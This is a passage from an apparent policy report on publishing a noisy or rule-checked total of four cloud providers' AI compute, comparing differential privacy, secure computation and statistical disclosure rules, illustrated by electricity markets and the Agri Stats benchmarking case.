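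Everybody knows that the large cloud providers exist, so the regulator could hide only changes of up to 0.5 million in one provider's figure. The standard deviation of the noise then falls to about 0.7 million. Suppose B knows C and D exactly and thinks A is equally likely to have 4.75 or 5.25 million. No noisy total can make B more than 73% sure of either value. If the two values were 2 million apart, the guarantee would allow B to become up to 98% sure.

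The table shows how these releases would affect B's estimate of A, which initially has an uncertainty of ± 0.6 million. The figures are based on normally distributed errors, which is only approximately true of Laplace noise and rounding.

| Release | Standard deviation of the error in the total (million) | B's error on A if it knows C and D to ± 0.3 each | B's error on A if it knows C and D to ± 0.1 each |
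|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Rounded to the nearest million | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Laplace noise hiding changes of 0.5 million | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Laplace noise hiding up to 6 million | 8.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The noise, unlike the spectators' figures, protects A even if B knows C and D exactly. B's error would then still be 0.46 million with the smaller amount of Laplace noise.

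### How epsilon adds up

If the regulator releases two totals with independent noise, their probabilities multiply, and so do the factors exp(ε₁) and exp(ε₂). The combined guarantee therefore has ε = ε₁ + ε₂. Ten releases at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 10, which allows the probability of the same outputs to differ between two neighbours by a factor of up to about 22,000. An observer could average ten noisy versions of the same total and cut the error from 0.7 million to about 0.2 million.

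To keep the total at ε = 1, each of ten releases can use only 0.1. Even when the regulator hides only changes of up to 0.5 million, the noise on each release then has a standard deviation of about 7 million. The regulator can't get around this by adding the same noise to different totals. If it added one random number to both the 13.0 million total and the 11.0 million total without D, subtracting one result from the other would cancel the noise and reveal D's figure exactly. It can, however, repeat a stored answer to the same question without increasing the total ε.

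For long series, normally distributed (Gaussian) noise can be more efficient than Laplace noise, but it requires a slightly weaker guarantee, which may fail with a small probability δ. Under an accounting method called zero-concentrated differential privacy, the standard deviation of the noise on each release grows with the square root of the number of releases. With δ at one in a million and the conversion formula that Ravi uses, ten releases would each need noise of about 8.5 million, more than with the Laplace mechanism. Gaussian noise becomes the better choice from fifteen releases onwards.

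Ravi tested such a budget on the Texas electricity market, whose operator publishes the price offers of about 1,271 generating units by name, so Ravi could check an attacker's guesses. The attacker knew every other unit in the target's fuel group and tried to estimate how much of the target's capacity its owner had offered at high prices. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true values, and the error in the market supply curve that users could draw from the release.

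| Release | ε for one unit's whole year | Error in the supply curve | Attacker's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact totals | no guarantee | 7% | 1.00 |
| Daily, with ε = 4 for each day | 164 | 9% | 0.92 |
| Daily, sharing one yearly budget | 10 | 49% | 0.33 |
| Monthly, sharing one yearly budget | 10 | 11% | 0.23 |
| Monthly, sharing a smaller yearly budget | 4 | 25% | 0.08 |

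The 7% error in the first row comes from a cap of 600 megawatts on each unit. A guarantee of ε = 4 for each day gave almost no protection over a year, because the attacker could average out the daily noise. With fewer releases, the monthly series was more accurate than the daily one at the same yearly ε and also revealed less.

In the trial, the correlation at ε = 10 rose from 0.23 to 0.56 when the attacker targeted all of a plant's units in a fuel group together. Protecting whole plants lowered it to 0.30 but doubled the noise. A compute regulator would likewise have to protect all of a company's data centres together, because a privacy guarantee for each one separately would leave the company's total exposed.

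Electricity is a much easier case than cloud computing, though. The Texas cap limits each contribution to under 3% of the 23 gigawatts that the largest fuel group offers, whereas provider A has 38% of the four providers' compute. Even with electricity, the noise hid the monthly changes that users might want to follow in the small fuel groups.

### Guarantees for very unequal companies

Statistical agencies have a similar difficulty with business data. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a large retailer or hospital that provides most of the jobs in a rural area. Noise large enough to hide that employer would ruin the area's statistics. The paper proposes per-record differential privacy, in which the privacy guarantee weakens as a record gets larger, according to a public rule. The agency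 can publish the rule but not a particular company's privacy loss, because anyone could use the two together to work out the company's size.

They apply the rule by splitting large records into pieces and adding enough Gaussian noise to hide one piece. A record split into *k* pieces then has *k*² times the basic privacy loss, which is that of an unsplit record. On simulated data with a few very large values, they achieved a median error of 10% while fewer than 1% of the records had more than the basic privacy loss. This works well when nearly all records are small, which isn't true of the four providers. With pieces of 0.5 million, D's record would be split into four pieces and A's into ten, so their privacy losses would be 16 and 100 times the basic amount.

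Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024), in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, show how badly splitting can treat the largest companies. If the pieces hold at most 10 employees, a company with 10,000 employees has a million times the privacy loss of a company with five. They propose two alternatives whose losses grow more slowly:

- The first transforms the total, for example by taking its fourth root, then adds noise and reverses the transformation. In their example this reduces the ratio between the same two companies' losses from a million to about 45.
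- The second adds noise directly, but from a distribution that produces very large errors more often than Gaussian noise does.

Finley and colleagues tried both methods on simulated records of 323,402 American business establishments, grouped into 1,095 industry-and-county totals. The fourth-root method was inaccurate. Three-quarters of its answers fell within 10% of the truth only among the largest fifth of the totals. The direct method's errors were similar to those of ordinary Gaussian noise, and its maximum privacy loss was much lower. However, it occasionally makes very large errors and protects some small companies less than Gaussian noise would.

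In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Kaitlyn Webb and colleagues argue that giving large companies a strictly weaker guarantee is hard to defend as policy, and that a business's existence is rarely a secret. They instead propose a guarantee that makes it hard to distinguish a company's true figure from any other value within an interval around it. They recommend intervals based on square roots, so that a larger company gets a wider interval in absolute terms but a narrower one relative to its size.

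A regulator could choose the intervals so that provider A's runs from about 4.5 to 5.5 million, and D's would then run from 1.7 to 2.3 million. The strength of the guarantee depends on a parameter μ. At μ = 1, an attacker who tests one value against another in the same interval, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect the second value at most 26% of the time when it is the true one. With the simplest version of the method, the total of 13.0 million would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 million. In exchange, the regulator gives up hiding larger differences, so anyone could still tell that A has far more than 2 million.

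Webb and colleagues tested their methods on confidential employment records for one American state. The estimates for all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true figures. The simplest method put the state's total employment 6,198 jobs too low, and a refined one put it 118 too low. But the test used an overall μ of about 2.3, at which the same attacker could be correct up to 74% of the time. The refined method also scales its noise to the largest company in each group, so it does best when no company dominates and is poorly suited to a total in which A has more than a third.

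### Why the providers must generate the noise together

Whoever generates the noise can subtract it, so if B or the regulator added all of it, that party would know the exact total. *Privacy-preserving Data Sharing on Vertically Partitioned Data* (2020) describes a simple alternative in which each party adds an equal share of the noise variance inside the encrypted computation. With four providers and a target standard deviation of 0.7 million, each provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 million.

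B knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it, which leaves noise of only 0.61 million in the total, less than the guarantee requires. If B and C pool their shares, the remaining noise is 0.5 million. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) addresses this by defining differential privacy for joint computations so that it must hold against every coalition up to a chosen size, which means the noise from everyone outside the coalition must be enough on its own.

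| Providers who might pool their noise | Noise each provider must add (million) | Noise in the published total (million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| One | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Two | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The third row is an example of a rule in *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* (2024). If half of the parties may collude, each must add twice as much noise, measured here by variance. Protection against three colluders doubles the standard deviation that the regulator sees. The figures assume Gaussian noise because the sum of Gaussian shares is also Gaussian. Laplace noise needs shares with a different distribution.

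Providers could avoid the excess by drawing the noise inside the secure computation, using random bits that they all contribute. None of them would then learn any part of the noise. This takes more computation, which should matter little for four companies and one total. It would also stop a provider from secretly leaving out its share of the noise.

### Noisy threshold tests

A regulator that needs only a yes-or-no answer can compare a noisy total with the threshold. If it adds Laplace noise to hide changes of 0.5 million at ε = 1, and the true total is 13.0 million, a test against 12 million gives the right answer 93% of the time. In the previous quarter, when the total was 11.3 million, the test would have wrongly returned "yes" 12% of the time. However, each test would use the full ε = 1.

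The sparse vector technique makes a long series of tests cheaper. It works in three steps:

1. The providers add Laplace noise to the threshold once, with *b* equal to twice the largest possible change divided by ε, and keep the noisy threshold secret.
2. Each quarter they add fresh Laplace noise to the total, with *b* twice as large again, and compare the two.
3. They answer "no" until the first "yes", and then stop.

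The whole series uses ε of the privacy budget, however many times the answer is "no". If one provider's figures were slightly higher throughout, a slightly higher noisy threshold would have produced the same run of "no" answers, so the noise in the threshold protects all of those answers. The limit on "yes" answers also stops B from finding its rivals' combined figure by binary search with false inputs, because the first "yes" ends the search.

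In the example, the threshold noise has *b* = 1 million and the quarterly noise has *b* = 2 million. With a threshold of 12 million, a first test would correctly answer "yes" at 13.0 million only 66% of the time, and would wrongly answer "yes" at 11.3 million 39% of the time. The technique needs less noise than separate tests under the same overall budget only from the fifth test onwards. If a "yes" brought new legal duties, the providers could often face them too early or too late.

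### Rounding, wide bands and delay

Rounding is easier to explain to the public than random noise, but it gives no comparable guarantee. A total rounded to 13 million shows with certainty that the true figure is between 12.5 and 13.5 million. Companies sometimes accept revealing such a range for their own figures. Webb and colleagues mention that Disneyland Resort reports its Orange County workforce as about 36,000, which probably means between 35,500 and 36,500.

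A wider band hides more on any one date. Before the release, B expects a total of 12.7 ± 0.73 million, so it would learn almost nothing from a band of 10 to 15 million. Neither would the regulator, if it has the same public estimates. But at 15% growth a quarter, the total would pass 15 million and then 20 million within a year. Each change of band, or of a rounded total, would reveal as much as a change in a threshold answer.

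Delay protects a company's current figures more than its past ones. If B could work out that A had 5.0 million a year ago, and knew that growth was between 10% and 20% a quarter, it could estimate A's current fleet at between 7.3 and 10.4 million. Competition authorities have also relied on delay, as in the settlement with Agri Stats, a benchmarking service for the meat industry. Prompt release can cause harm. In Alberta's electricity market, the operator published each hour's offers shortly afterwards without the sellers' names. Ravi cites an estimate by analysts at the market's surveillance body that this raised the average price by about 4%, or roughly $1.1 billion in total from 2010 to 2015.

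But waiting also gives an attacker time to collect better outside data. PJM, another American grid operator, publishes offers after four months and replaces the units' names with codes. Ravi applied PJM's rules to the Texas records and tried to match the coded units to power plants using public data. The top guess was right for 25% of the units tested in 2025 but only 15% in 2026. Most of the difference arose because the government had not yet published its full survey for 2026, so an attacker who waited would do better.

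### What the noise costs the regulator

If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.7 million, 95% of the answers to a true total of 13.0 million would fall between 11.5 and 14.5 million. These answers would show the industry's approximate size but would be a poor guide to quarterly growth. If two successive totals shared a privacy budget of ε = 1, their difference would have a standard deviation of 2 million, which is more than the actual growth of 1.7 million.

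Ravi offers a way to check in advance whether a noisy series will be useful. If the true values vary over time with standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation σ, the correlation between the published and true values will be about

*s* / √(*s*² + σ²).

Four quarterly totals that start at 13.0 million and grow by 15% a quarter have a standard deviation, *s*, of about 2.5 million. Splitting a privacy budget of ε = 1 among them adds noise with a standard deviation, σ, of about 2.8 million, so the correlation between the true and noisy totals is 0.67. The regulator would probably see that the industry was growing, but not by how much in any quarter.

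It could improve accuracy by choosing a larger ε. The theory doesn't determine which value is safe. The US Census Bureau used ε = 17.14 for the data on people in its 2020 redistricting release. At ε = 5, the noise on a single total would fall to 0.14 million, but one value for A could then become up to 148 times as likely as another value half a million away.

The regulator could also receive the exact total under a legal duty of secrecy and publish only a noisy one. Ravi suggests a similar division for electricity, where the official market monitor already has the exact records and so doesn't need the public release. The noise would protect the providers from rivals and the public but not from the regulator, which could still estimate each provider's figure by combining the exact total with market estimates.

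No type of noise can make a published total both accurate for the regulator and uninformative to a rival who knows the other providers' figures. If the total is accurate to within 0.3 million, the rival can subtract the known figures and learn A's compute to within 0.3 million.

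## Minimum-participant and concentration rules in use

Statistical agencies often publish exact business totals, without added noise. They collect sales or employment figures from companies under a promise of confidentiality, then decide whether each total is safe to release. A minimum-participant rule sets how many companies a total must include, and a concentration rule limits the share that the largest one or two may contribute. If a total fails either rule, the agency withholds it or combines it with others.

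### Why the usual minimum is three

With only two contributors, each can work out the other's figure, so three is the smallest number that prevents any company acting alone from working out another's exact figure. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on statistical confidentiality, gives three as the normal minimum. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, which reviewed 14 US agencies using answers from 2004, found that they routinely used three for the same reason. NASS, the statistics service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), uses three for its Census of Agriculture.

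Some agencies set higher minimums. According to the 2004 answers, the National Center for Health Statistics required five cases. The tax authority required three observations for figures at state level and above, and ten for smaller areas.

British law also uses a threshold of five, but for a different purpose. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 forbids officials to reveal how many companies contributed to a figure if there were fewer than five. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the current guidance from the British government's Government Analysis Function, explains that knowing the exact number makes it easier to work out the companies' individual figures. A regulator of four well-known cloud providers would find it very hard to keep that number secret.

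The main argument for a higher minimum is that companies might pool their figures to work out another contributor's. If an agency thinks three contributors might pool theirs, it needs at least five in the total: the three, their target and one more whose figure they don't know. sdcTools questions whether this is practical, because an agency rarely knows how many companies to allow for. If 99 of 100 contributors were listed companies that had to publish their figures, anyone could subtract those from the total to find the last one, but the agency could hardly require 101 contributors for every total. Cloud computing has a similar problem, since CoreWeave has published its chip counts and would count toward the minimum without helping to hide any other company's figure.

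Agencies also have to decide what counts as one contributor. The British guidance applies the minimum to whole corporate groups, because a total for three sites with the same owner would reveal that owner's figure. A compute regulator would likewise have to count corporate groups, not data centres or subsidiaries.

Even five separate contributors may not be enough. The British guidance gives the example of five people who earn an average of £244 a week. One earns £1,000 and the others £70, £60, £50 and £40. The person on £70 can multiply the average by five and subtract £70 to get £1,150, which is within 15% of the highest earner's pay.

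### The dominance rule

Concentration rules are meant to catch cases like this. Write *X* for the total and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the contributions, from largest to smallest. Under the (*n*, *k*) dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the *n* largest contributors make up more than *k* per cent of it:

*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X*.

When *n* is 1, the rule guards against an outsider who uses the total as an estimate of the largest company's figure. If that company makes up 90% of the total, the estimate is only 11% too high. The British guidance gives (1, 60), (1, 75) and (2, 90) as examples.

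The best-known American version requires at least three respondents and allows none of them more than 60% of the total. USDA's Economic Research Service adopted it in 1989, with an exception for respondents who gave written permission. The four providers' total of 13.0 million H100-equivalents passes because A has 38% of it.

Another part of USDA found the same rule too strict for frequent reports. From April 2001 it collected livestock data from meat packers two or three times a day. According to USDA's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001), in the first ten weeks or so the rule forced it to withhold 703 of 2,376 scheduled daily reports, about 30%. It therefore replaced the rule with one that looks at the previous 60 days:

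- at least three companies must report at least half the time;
- no company may provide more than 70% of the data;
- no company may be the only one reporting more than 20% of the time.

USDA's new rule would have blocked fewer than 2% of the same reports. The agency could relax its rule because the mix of companies varied, apparently at random, from one report to the next, and because it kept the number and names of the companies secret. A quarterly total from the same four cloud providers would meet neither condition.

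A dominance rule with *n* = 1 also does not account for what the second-largest contributor knows. Suppose three providers contribute to a regional total, A with 5.0 million, B with 3.5 million and a third with 0.4 million. A has 56% of the 8.9 million, so the total satisfies the 60% limit. But B can subtract its own 3.5 million to get 5.4 million, which is only 8% more than A's true figure.

### The p-percent rule

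The p-percent rule tests for exactly this subtraction. A total is unsafe if

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

The *p* per cent rule assumes that the second-largest contributor subtracts its own figure from the total and takes the rest as an estimate of the largest contributor's figure. This estimate is too high by the sum of the remaining contributions, and the rule requires that error to be at least *p* per cent of the largest contributor's figure. No contributor could use this method to estimate another company's figure with a smaller percentage error, so one test protects every company as long as contributors don't pool their figures.

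The *p*% rule is now the concentration rule that official guidance most often recommends. The British guidance of August 2026 combines it with a minimum number of contributors, uses *p* = 10 as its example and gives a usual range of 5 to 25. *Statistical disclosure control* (Hundepool and de Wolf, 2011) gives a range of 5 to 15 for Statistics Netherlands. In the United States, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis were using the rule by 2004, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics was switching to it from dominance rules. NASS applies it to the Census of Agriculture.

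With *p* = 10, the four providers' total passes. Subtracting A's and B's figures leaves 4.5 million, and the rule requires only 10% of A's figure, or 0.5 million. The regional total fails because only 0.4 million is left, though it would pass at *p* = 5.

sdcTools recommends this rule over a dominance rule with *n* = 2, which also allows for the second-largest contributor but can block totals unnecessarily. In its example, a total of 110,000 includes contributions of 52,000 and 50,000. The second-largest company would estimate the largest at 60,000, which is 15% too high, so the total passes at *p* = 10. The matching dominance rule, with *k* = 90.9, would block it because the top two have almost 93% of the total.

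Passing the p-percent rule gives little protection, however, if rivals are well informed. *Using Uncertainty Intervals to Analyze Confidentiality Rules for Magnitude Data in Tables* (Massell 2006) explains that the rule assumes an observer knows only that each smaller company's figure lies between zero and an upper bound at least twice the true value. In the running example, under that assumption, B would know only that C and D together have between 0 and 9.0 million, and could place A anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5 million. But public estimates of market share had given B a figure of 4.6 ± 0.6 million for A before it saw any total.

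### The pq rule

The pq rule, also called the prior-posterior rule, allows for such knowledge. It assumes that the second-largest contributor can already estimate the smaller contributions to within *q* per cent. A total is unsafe if

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/*q*) × *x*₁.

If *q* is 100, this is the p-percent rule. A smaller *q* means a better-informed observer and a stricter test. The US Energy Information Administration was using the rule in 2004, with secret parameters. *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) mentions its use in Canada's annual survey of manufacturers.

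Suppose the regulator wants to stop B from estimating A's figure to within 15%. If B can estimate C and D only to within 20%, its error on their combined 4.5 million could be up to 0.9 million. That is 18% of A's figure, so the total passes. If B can estimate C and D to within 10%, its error is at most 0.45 million, or 9% of A's figure, and the total fails.

The second case does not fit the American definition of the rule, which requires *p* to be smaller than *q* because *q* describes how well people can already estimate any company, including the largest. If B already knew A to within 10%, the regulator could not promise to keep B's error above 15%. When *p* is smaller than *q*, the four providers' total fails only if *p* is more than nine-tenths of *q*, for example if *p* is 9.5 and *q* is 10. A regulator that thinks B knows C and D better than it knows A would need one figure for C and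 D and another for A.

The regulator would also have to decide what "within *q* per cent" means. B's public estimates of C and D had a combined standard deviation of 0.42 million, about 9% of their true total. If the regulator set *q* at 9%, the total would fail at *p* = 15, but it would pass if the regulator set *q* at two standard deviations, or 19%, to cover about 95% of B's possible errors.

| Rule | All four: 5.0, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0 million | Region: 5.0, 3.5 and 0.4 million |
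|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | passes | passes |
| At least three, none above 60% | passes (A has 38%) | passes (A has 56%) |
| Top two no more than 90% | passes (65%) | fails (96%) |
| p-percent, *p* = 10 | passes (4.5 left, 0.5 needed) | fails (0.4 left, 0.5 needed) |
| pq, *p* = 15 and *q* = 20 | passes (3.75 needed) | fails (3.75 needed) |
| pq, *p* = 15 and *q* = 10 | fails (7.5 needed) | fails (7.5 needed) |

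None of these rules, as applied here, accounts for coalitions of companies that pool their figures, but an agency can adjust the p-percent rule to do so. Massell describes a version that subtracts the figures of every company in the coalition from the total, as well as the largest company's figure. If B and C pooled their figures and subtracted them from the total, they would get 7.0 million for A and D together. That is 40% more than A's figure, so the total would still pass at *p* = 10. If D joined them, they could calculate A's figure exactly, and the total would fail at any *p*.

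British officials consider it unlikely that separate companies will combine their figures, and treat the risk as acceptable. But someone could have several companies' figures without the companies colluding. sdcTools gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies whose figures make up a total. A chip supplier or auditor that served several cloud providers might be in a similar position.

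### What publishing or withholding a total reveals

Publishing a total gives extra information to rivals who know the rule. Suppose B knows that the regulator applies the pq rule with *p* = 15 and *q* = 20, and that A is the largest provider and B the second-largest. When the regulator publishes the total of 13.0 million, B can infer that C and D together have at least three-quarters as much as A. A, C and D have 9.5 million between them, so A can have at most 9.5/1.75, or about 5.4 million. Without the rule, B's upper limit for A would have been 9.5 million. The p-percent rule with *p* = 10 would have lowered it only to 8.6 million, so the stricter rule reveals more when a total passes.

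Withholding a total can also reveal information. If the regulator published totals for other regions but withheld the 8.9 million total, and B knew that the reason was a p-percent rule with *p* = 10, B could infer that the smaller providers in that region together had less than a tenth of A's capacity.

For this reason, British guidance says that producers should keep their parameters secret, and sdcTools calls this secrecy essential. In one of Cox's examples, a withheld figure of 10 belongs to a single company, and an intruder can tell from the rest of the table that it lies between 2 and 15. If the intruder also knows that *p* is 20, the range shrinks to 2.5 to 12.5. The intruder may be able to infer *p* without being told, because each such range also gives an upper limit for *p*, and a large census contains many of these ranges.

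A compute regulator would find it harder to keep a concentration rule's parameters secret. If the providers ran the computation themselves, the software would have to contain the parameters or receive them in encrypted form. The result of a concentration test would also leak information about the hidden figures, because it is another yes-or-no answer about them. A minimum-participant rule avoids this leak because it depends only on who takes part, so a refusal reveals nothing about any provider's size.

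### Secondary suppression

Once an agency withholds an unsafe figure, it usually has to withhold others that are safe on their own, so that nobody can recover the first by subtraction. Statisticians call this secondary suppression.

Withholding the second figure must also leave enough uncertainty about the first. Readers can use the published figures to calculate the highest and lowest values a withheld figure could have. For the regional total of 8.9 million, the p-percent rule with *p* = 10 requires the highest possible value to be at least 9.0 million. B's upper limit for A would then be at least 5.5 million, 10% more than A has. The required margin above the total is only 0.1 million because the total narrowly failed the rule.

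Contributors can undo the protection if they know one of the withheld figures. Suppose D is the only provider in the north-west, with 0.6 million, and C is the only one in the south, with 0.9 million. The regulator withholds both regions, but readers can work out from the national total that the two regions have 1.5 million together. C can subtract its own 0.9 million to get D's figure, and D can get C's the same way. To prevent this, the regulator would have to withhold a third region.

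With only four providers, many regions may have one or two contributors, so suppressing unsafe figures could remove most of the table. British guidance estimates that each unsafe figure can require up to three secondary suppressions. It also warns that suppression generally doesn't prevent differencing between tables with different categories, and advises agencies to always use the same categories.

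### The Boston pay survey and other minimums of five

The Boston pay surveys used secure computation in practice, and their designers recommended a minimum of five contributors. Baccarini and colleagues report that the surveys began in 2015 and continued until 2017, with more participants and additional breakdowns, including by race.

However, leakage does not drop sharply at five contributors. If all contributors are alike and one is curious, going from four to five lowers the average leakage in the normal model only from 0.29 to 0.21 bits.

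US competition authorities also chose five, for surveys in which competitors exchange information through an intermediary. Their concern was that companies which can see one another's prices or costs may stop competing. Under a policy statement of 1993, updated in 1996, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a "safety zone" for lawful exchanges in health care. The American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* lists its conditions:

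- a third party runs the survey;
- the data are more than three months old;
- at least five providers contribute to each statistic;
- no provider accounts for more than 25% of it, on a weighted basis;
- recipients cannot identify any provider's figures.

Companies in other industries relied on the same conditions. The FTC described the safety zone in general guidance in 2014, according to the National Law Review.

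The Department withdrew its policy statements on 3 February 2023, LexBlog reports. The FTC followed on 14 July, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Joins DOJ In Withdrawing from Long-Standing Health Care Antitrust Policy Statements* (2023). Mekki, a Department official, had questioned whether five participants and a three-month delay were still enough. The National Law Review reports that algorithms could now extract competitors' strategies from large amounts of old, aggregated data, and that the Department had seen harmful conduct that met many or all of the conditions. B exploits the same weaknesses when it combines a total with public estimates.

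The agencies have been slow to replace the old rules. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, before drafting any new guidelines, they opened an inquiry (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). The FTC lists data sharing among the subjects on which it wants comments. The agencies later extended the deadline to 21 May, which Pillsbury (2026) took as a sign that they were still gathering information. Some early commenters asked for safe harbours to return. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in a lawsuit over turkey producers' use of the benchmarking service Agri Stats (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

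The cloud providers' total would not have qualified for the old safety zone. It has only four contributors, and two of them, A (38%) and B (27%), exceed the 25% limit. A total with four contributors can meet that limit only if each contributes exactly 25%.

### How a regulator could release a total from four providers

Adding a fifth, smaller provider would satisfy a minimum of five but hardly add to B's uncertainty. Meeting the 25% limit would be much harder. New providers would have to add 7.0 million between them, raising the total to 20.0 million, to bring A's 5.0 million down to a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so even a worldwide total might barely have met the limit.

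Adding another large company would help more. If the regulator added a company the size of Meta, with 2.3 million, and B could estimate that figure to within ± 0.3 million, B's error on A after seeing the total would rise from 0.35 to 0.39 million, and the leakage would fall from 0.79 to 0.61 bits. But Meta has no cloud business, so the regulator would then be measuring who owns compute rather than what cloud providers can offer.

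Merging categories works well for breakdowns. USDA groups neighbouring areas so that it can publish regional livestock figures, according to its *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline*. A compute regulator could likewise combine the region that failed the p-percent rule with others until the result passed. But with four providers, merging can go no further than the national total, which still has only four contributors. Averaging several quarters wouldn't add contributors either.

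The regulator could also ask for consent. NASS (2026) publishes results that identify a farm only if the farmer has approved in writing, and British law similarly allows publication with a business's written consent. In the regional example, A's consent would be enough. A would no longer need protection, so the regulator would test how well A could estimate B. A would subtract its own 5.0 million from the total and get 3.9 million. This estimate is 11% above B's true figure, so the total passes at *p* = 10.

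Publishing a national total with fewer than five contributors would probably require consent from all four providers, since the minimum protects each of them, so any one of them could veto it. For some of its agricultural estimates, NASS required everyone at risk of disclosure to agree, let them change their minds and renewed the agreements every five years. Asking four companies is easy, but they treat these figures as trade secrets. The largest has the most to lose from a published total, so it may have the most reason to refuse. The providers' consent also might not satisfy the antitrust authorities if these competitors agreed among themselves to release figures that exposed one another.

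In foreign-trade statistics, European agencies protect a company's figures only if the company asks, because the usual rules would force them to withhold a very large part of their detailed tables. According to sdcTools, this caused no serious complaints for a long time. Most traders may not care about protection, but a large cloud provider would almost certainly ask for it.

The US Energy Information Administration proposed to publish some statistics on energy supply, another industry with a few very large companies, without disclosure protections. It had concluded that withholding every figure that might reveal a company's data would seriously reduce the statistics' value, and it invited public comments on the proposal. When it adopted such a policy, it warned companies before they reported that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate their figures. A compute regulator could do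 the same if it decided that the total's value to the public outweighed the providers' secrecy, but it could not then promise them output privacy.

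## Case reports from data-centre statistics and industry benchmarking

Meat processors, tractor makers and data-centre operators have all supplied confidential figures for shared industry statistics. In each case a central collector saw every company's data, so there was no secure aggregation. But each case also raised the question of what rivals can learn from the results, which cryptography does not answer.

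### What meat processors sent to Agri Stats and got back

Agri Stats is an Indiana company that compares meat processors' costs, output and prices. The US government sued it in 2023, and six states joined the case. They alleged that its reports helped competing processors raise prices and limit supply. The Federal Register (2026) reproduces the complaint, the proposed settlement and the government's explanation of both. The table shows how the complaint describes the three industries.

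| Market | Companies named as contributors | Their combined market share | Share of the largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chicken | 21 | at least 90% | top three, over 50% |
| Pork | 8 | at least 80% | top three, over 60% |
| Turkey | 15 | about 90% | top four, over 50% |

According to the complaint, Agri Stats took data directly from the processors' accounting systems, including the customer, price and quantity for every sale. It audited the data and sent back reports, some of them weekly, that ran to hundreds of pages. Many had a separate line for each plant, with a number in place of the plant's name, but Agri Stats also told readers which companies and plants were taking part. A processor had to supply complete data to get the reports. Supermarkets, restaurants and farmers could not buy them.

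These reports were far more detailed than one industry total. An equivalent report on cloud computing would list every large data centre under a code number, with its capacity, running costs and wages.

### How a processor could identify its rivals

The government called the reports "loosely anonymized" and alleged that many processors routinely identified the companies in them. A processor might recognise a plant from an unusual feature of its operations or products. It could then find that plant in another report by matching figures, because Agri Stats often printed them to four decimal places and a number that precise would match only one line. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified to using this method. The complaint also quotes a Butterball employee who boasted, "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty". It alleges that customers told Agri Stats about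 the practice and that Agri Stats did nothing to stop it.

Some of the averages were open to exact subtraction. For each product, a weekly sales report on chicken gave the reader its own quantity and average price, along with the industry's quantity and average price. The complaint says that some averages covered only two processors, the reader and one other. In that case,

rival's price = (industry quantity × industry price − own quantity × own price) / (industry quantity − own quantity).

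Suppose a processor sold 40,000 pounds at $2.00 a pound, and the report showed industry sales of 100,000 pounds at an average of $2.12. The rival must have sold 60,000 pounds for $132,000, or $2.20 a pound.

The reports also ranked each processor's price. In the complaint's example, a processor ranked seventh out of eight, so it knew that only one competitor charged less. A rank is like a threshold answer with the reader's own price as the threshold. The government argued that a processor could learn from a low rank that it could raise its price with little risk of losing customers.

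### What the courts have and have not found

No court has ruled on whether the government's allegations are true. In February 2026 the judge refused to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties settled before trial, and Agri Stats admitted nothing.

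Agri Stats denied harming competition. It told the court that the government had no evidence of anticompetitive effects in any of the three markets, according to MLex's *Agri Stats files reply for judgment against US DOJ's information-sharing case* (2025). After the settlement, its president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). Agri-Pulse quotes Scholer as saying that producers use the reports to benchmark their performance. None of these statements addresses whether readers could identify one another.

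A judge has examined that question in a separate case, which turkey buyers brought against the processors and Agri Stats. The opinion of July 2026, US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), covers five processors and finds the buyers' broad claim about identification unsupported for them. The evidence varied by company:

- Butterball was said to have identified rivals in two kinds of report, and once to have found Cargill's prices in a third.
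- Jennie-O had made some attempts to work out competitors' prices, using outside information.
- Perdue had written one email that narrowed the top-ranked company down to two candidates, based on a remark by an Agri Stats employee.
- The buyers found no attempts by Prestage or Foster.

The judge contrasted this with a similar case about pork, where there was evidence that processors had tried to identify their rivals and had succeeded an estimated 60% of the time. Pork has fewer large companies than turkey, which may have made rivals easier to identify, though the judge did not give that explanation.

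The buyers' experts also described ways to calculate a competitor's price from one of the turkey sales reports. The judge gave these methods little weight because nobody had shown that a processor had used them. The same caution applies to the calculations about provider B in the invented example, which show what B could infer from a total but not whether a real cloud provider would try.

A company may have easier ways to find out its competitors' figures. In the turkey case, the court's record includes emails in which executives passed on competitors' production plans after trade association meetings. In August 2009 an executive at Cooper Farms wrote that the company was "now swapping production results, in confidence, with Prestage Farms". This email suggests that competitors sometimes pool their figures, which British statistical officials treat as unlikely.

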